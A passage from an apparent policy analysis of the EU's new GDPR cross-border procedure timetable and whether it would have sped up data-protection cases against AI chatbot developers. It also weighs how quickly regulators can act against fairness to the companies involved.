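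eucrim writes that regular investigations should conclude within 15 months. That is too optimistic, because the 15 months run only to a draft decision. In the text by the European Parliament and Council, together with the GDPR itself, a complaint in an ordinary case can go through these steps:

- up to six weeks for the authority that received it to pass it to the presumed lead authority,
- up to six more weeks for that authority to confirm that the case is its own,
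- up to 15 months for the draft decision,
- four weeks for other authorities to object,
- up to one month for the final decision.

The total is about 600 days, almost exactly as long as Italy took from the leak to the fine. If the case is exceptionally complex, the lead authority can extend the 15 months once, by up to 12 months, which would bring the total to about 32 months. A dispute between authorities that goes to the European Data Protection Board could add about another six months, making the case slightly longer than Canada's.

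A simplified procedure cuts the time for a draft decision to 12 months, but it is meant for cases that resemble earlier ones. The regulation's preamble says the procedure shouldn't normally apply to cases that affect many people in several countries or raise a general legal question. A complaint about a popular chatbot is likely to do both.

#### What happens if an authority is late

A late decision is still valid, so a missed deadline doesn't help the company. It can help the complainant, because a court deciding whether an authority has failed to handle a complaint must now consider whether the authority met the deadlines. Arthur Cox calls the timetable tight for complex investigations and expects some cases to still involve lengthy talks between parties with very different views.

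Other authorities can also act when the lead authority is slow. If the lead authority extends its deadline, another authority can tell it that people's rights need protection. If the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, the other authority can adopt a temporary measure in its own country without proving urgency. With a full extension, this takes at least 27 months from when the lead authority confirmed the case as its own. That may help someone with a long-running complaint, but by then the developer will almost certainly have updated the model many times.

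The rule on an investigation's scope could save more time. The lead authority has three months to send its counterparts a summary of the main issues. If they can't agree on what a complaint-based investigation should cover, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent decision. Such disputes used to surface only after the lead authority had drafted its decision, as in noyb's complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

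#### Would it have changed the cases in the table?

The new timetable doesn't apply to any of these cases, because it covers only complaints filed and investigations opened after 2 April 2027. Even if it had been in force earlier, it would have made little difference to most of them. The Canadian and FTC cases are outside the EU. OpenAI had no European establishment when the Garante banned ChatGPT, and DeepSeek has none now, so neither case had a lead authority to hold to a deadline. Google and Meta waited because of informal talks, for which the regulation sets no timetable. The regulation also has no rule for a company that acquires a European establishment mid-case, the issue that decided OpenAI's appeal in Rome.

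noyb's complaint about the wrong birth date would have gained the most. Austria's authority took about five months to send it to Ireland and would have had six weeks. Ireland's draft decision would have been due around October 2025, or October 2026 with the longest extension. Both dates have passed, so noyb would have had a much stronger argument in court that Ireland had failed to handle the complaint.

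The effect on Ireland's two open Grok inquiries is harder to predict. The regulation covers cases that an authority opens on its own initiative, but the 15-month period starts when the lead authority confirms its competence over a complaint, so the start date is unclear for cases without one. A 15-month limit counted from the opening of the first inquiry, in April 2025, would have expired in July 2026.

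The regulation requires the Board to publish the average length of complaint-based and own-initiative cases every year. That will make it much easier to check whether the deadlines work.

### Does speed cost fairness?

Companies can fairly object that an authority that acts quickly may make mistakes. A ban deprives users of a service and may damage a company that has done nothing unlawful. Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026 although, by its account, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Haste can also weaken the authority's own case. Luxembourg's fine against Amazon failed because the authority hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality, and those assessments take time.

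The objection is strongest against quick final decisions, and the new EU regulation addresses it. A lead authority that plans to find an infringement must give the company its facts, evidence and legal reasoning, access to the file, and three to six weeks to reply. The draft decision can't rely on allegations that the company had no chance to answer. But six weeks is less than a tenth of a 15-month timetable, so an authority could work much faster without shortening the company's time to reply.

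Interim measures don't settle whether the company broke the law, and they can be reviewed quickly. The Garante reconsidered its ChatGPT ban within 12 days. An Irish court order made without notice to the company lasts at most seven working days. Under the new regulation, an authority that wants the Board to extend a three-month urgent measure must ask at least four weeks before it expires and include the views of the lead authority and, where relevant, the company's local office.

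Courts can be slower. In OpenAI's challenge to the Italian fine, the Rome court scheduled a hearing on interim relief on 12 February 2025 and ruled on 21 March, 37 days later. Its final judgment took almost another year. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because the dispute at that stage concerned money and an information campaign. A 37-day wait to release a model would have been more than half the usual gap between OpenAI's flagship releases.

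The reply to the fairness objection is therefore convincing for very short measures but less so for long ones. A mistaken order that lasts a week loses a developer some sales, but one that lasts three months could make it miss a whole release cycle and let a competitor overtake it before anyone corrected the mistake. An authority that wants to hold back a frontier model would have a stronger case if it asked for one or two weeks at first and had to justify any extension at a hearing.
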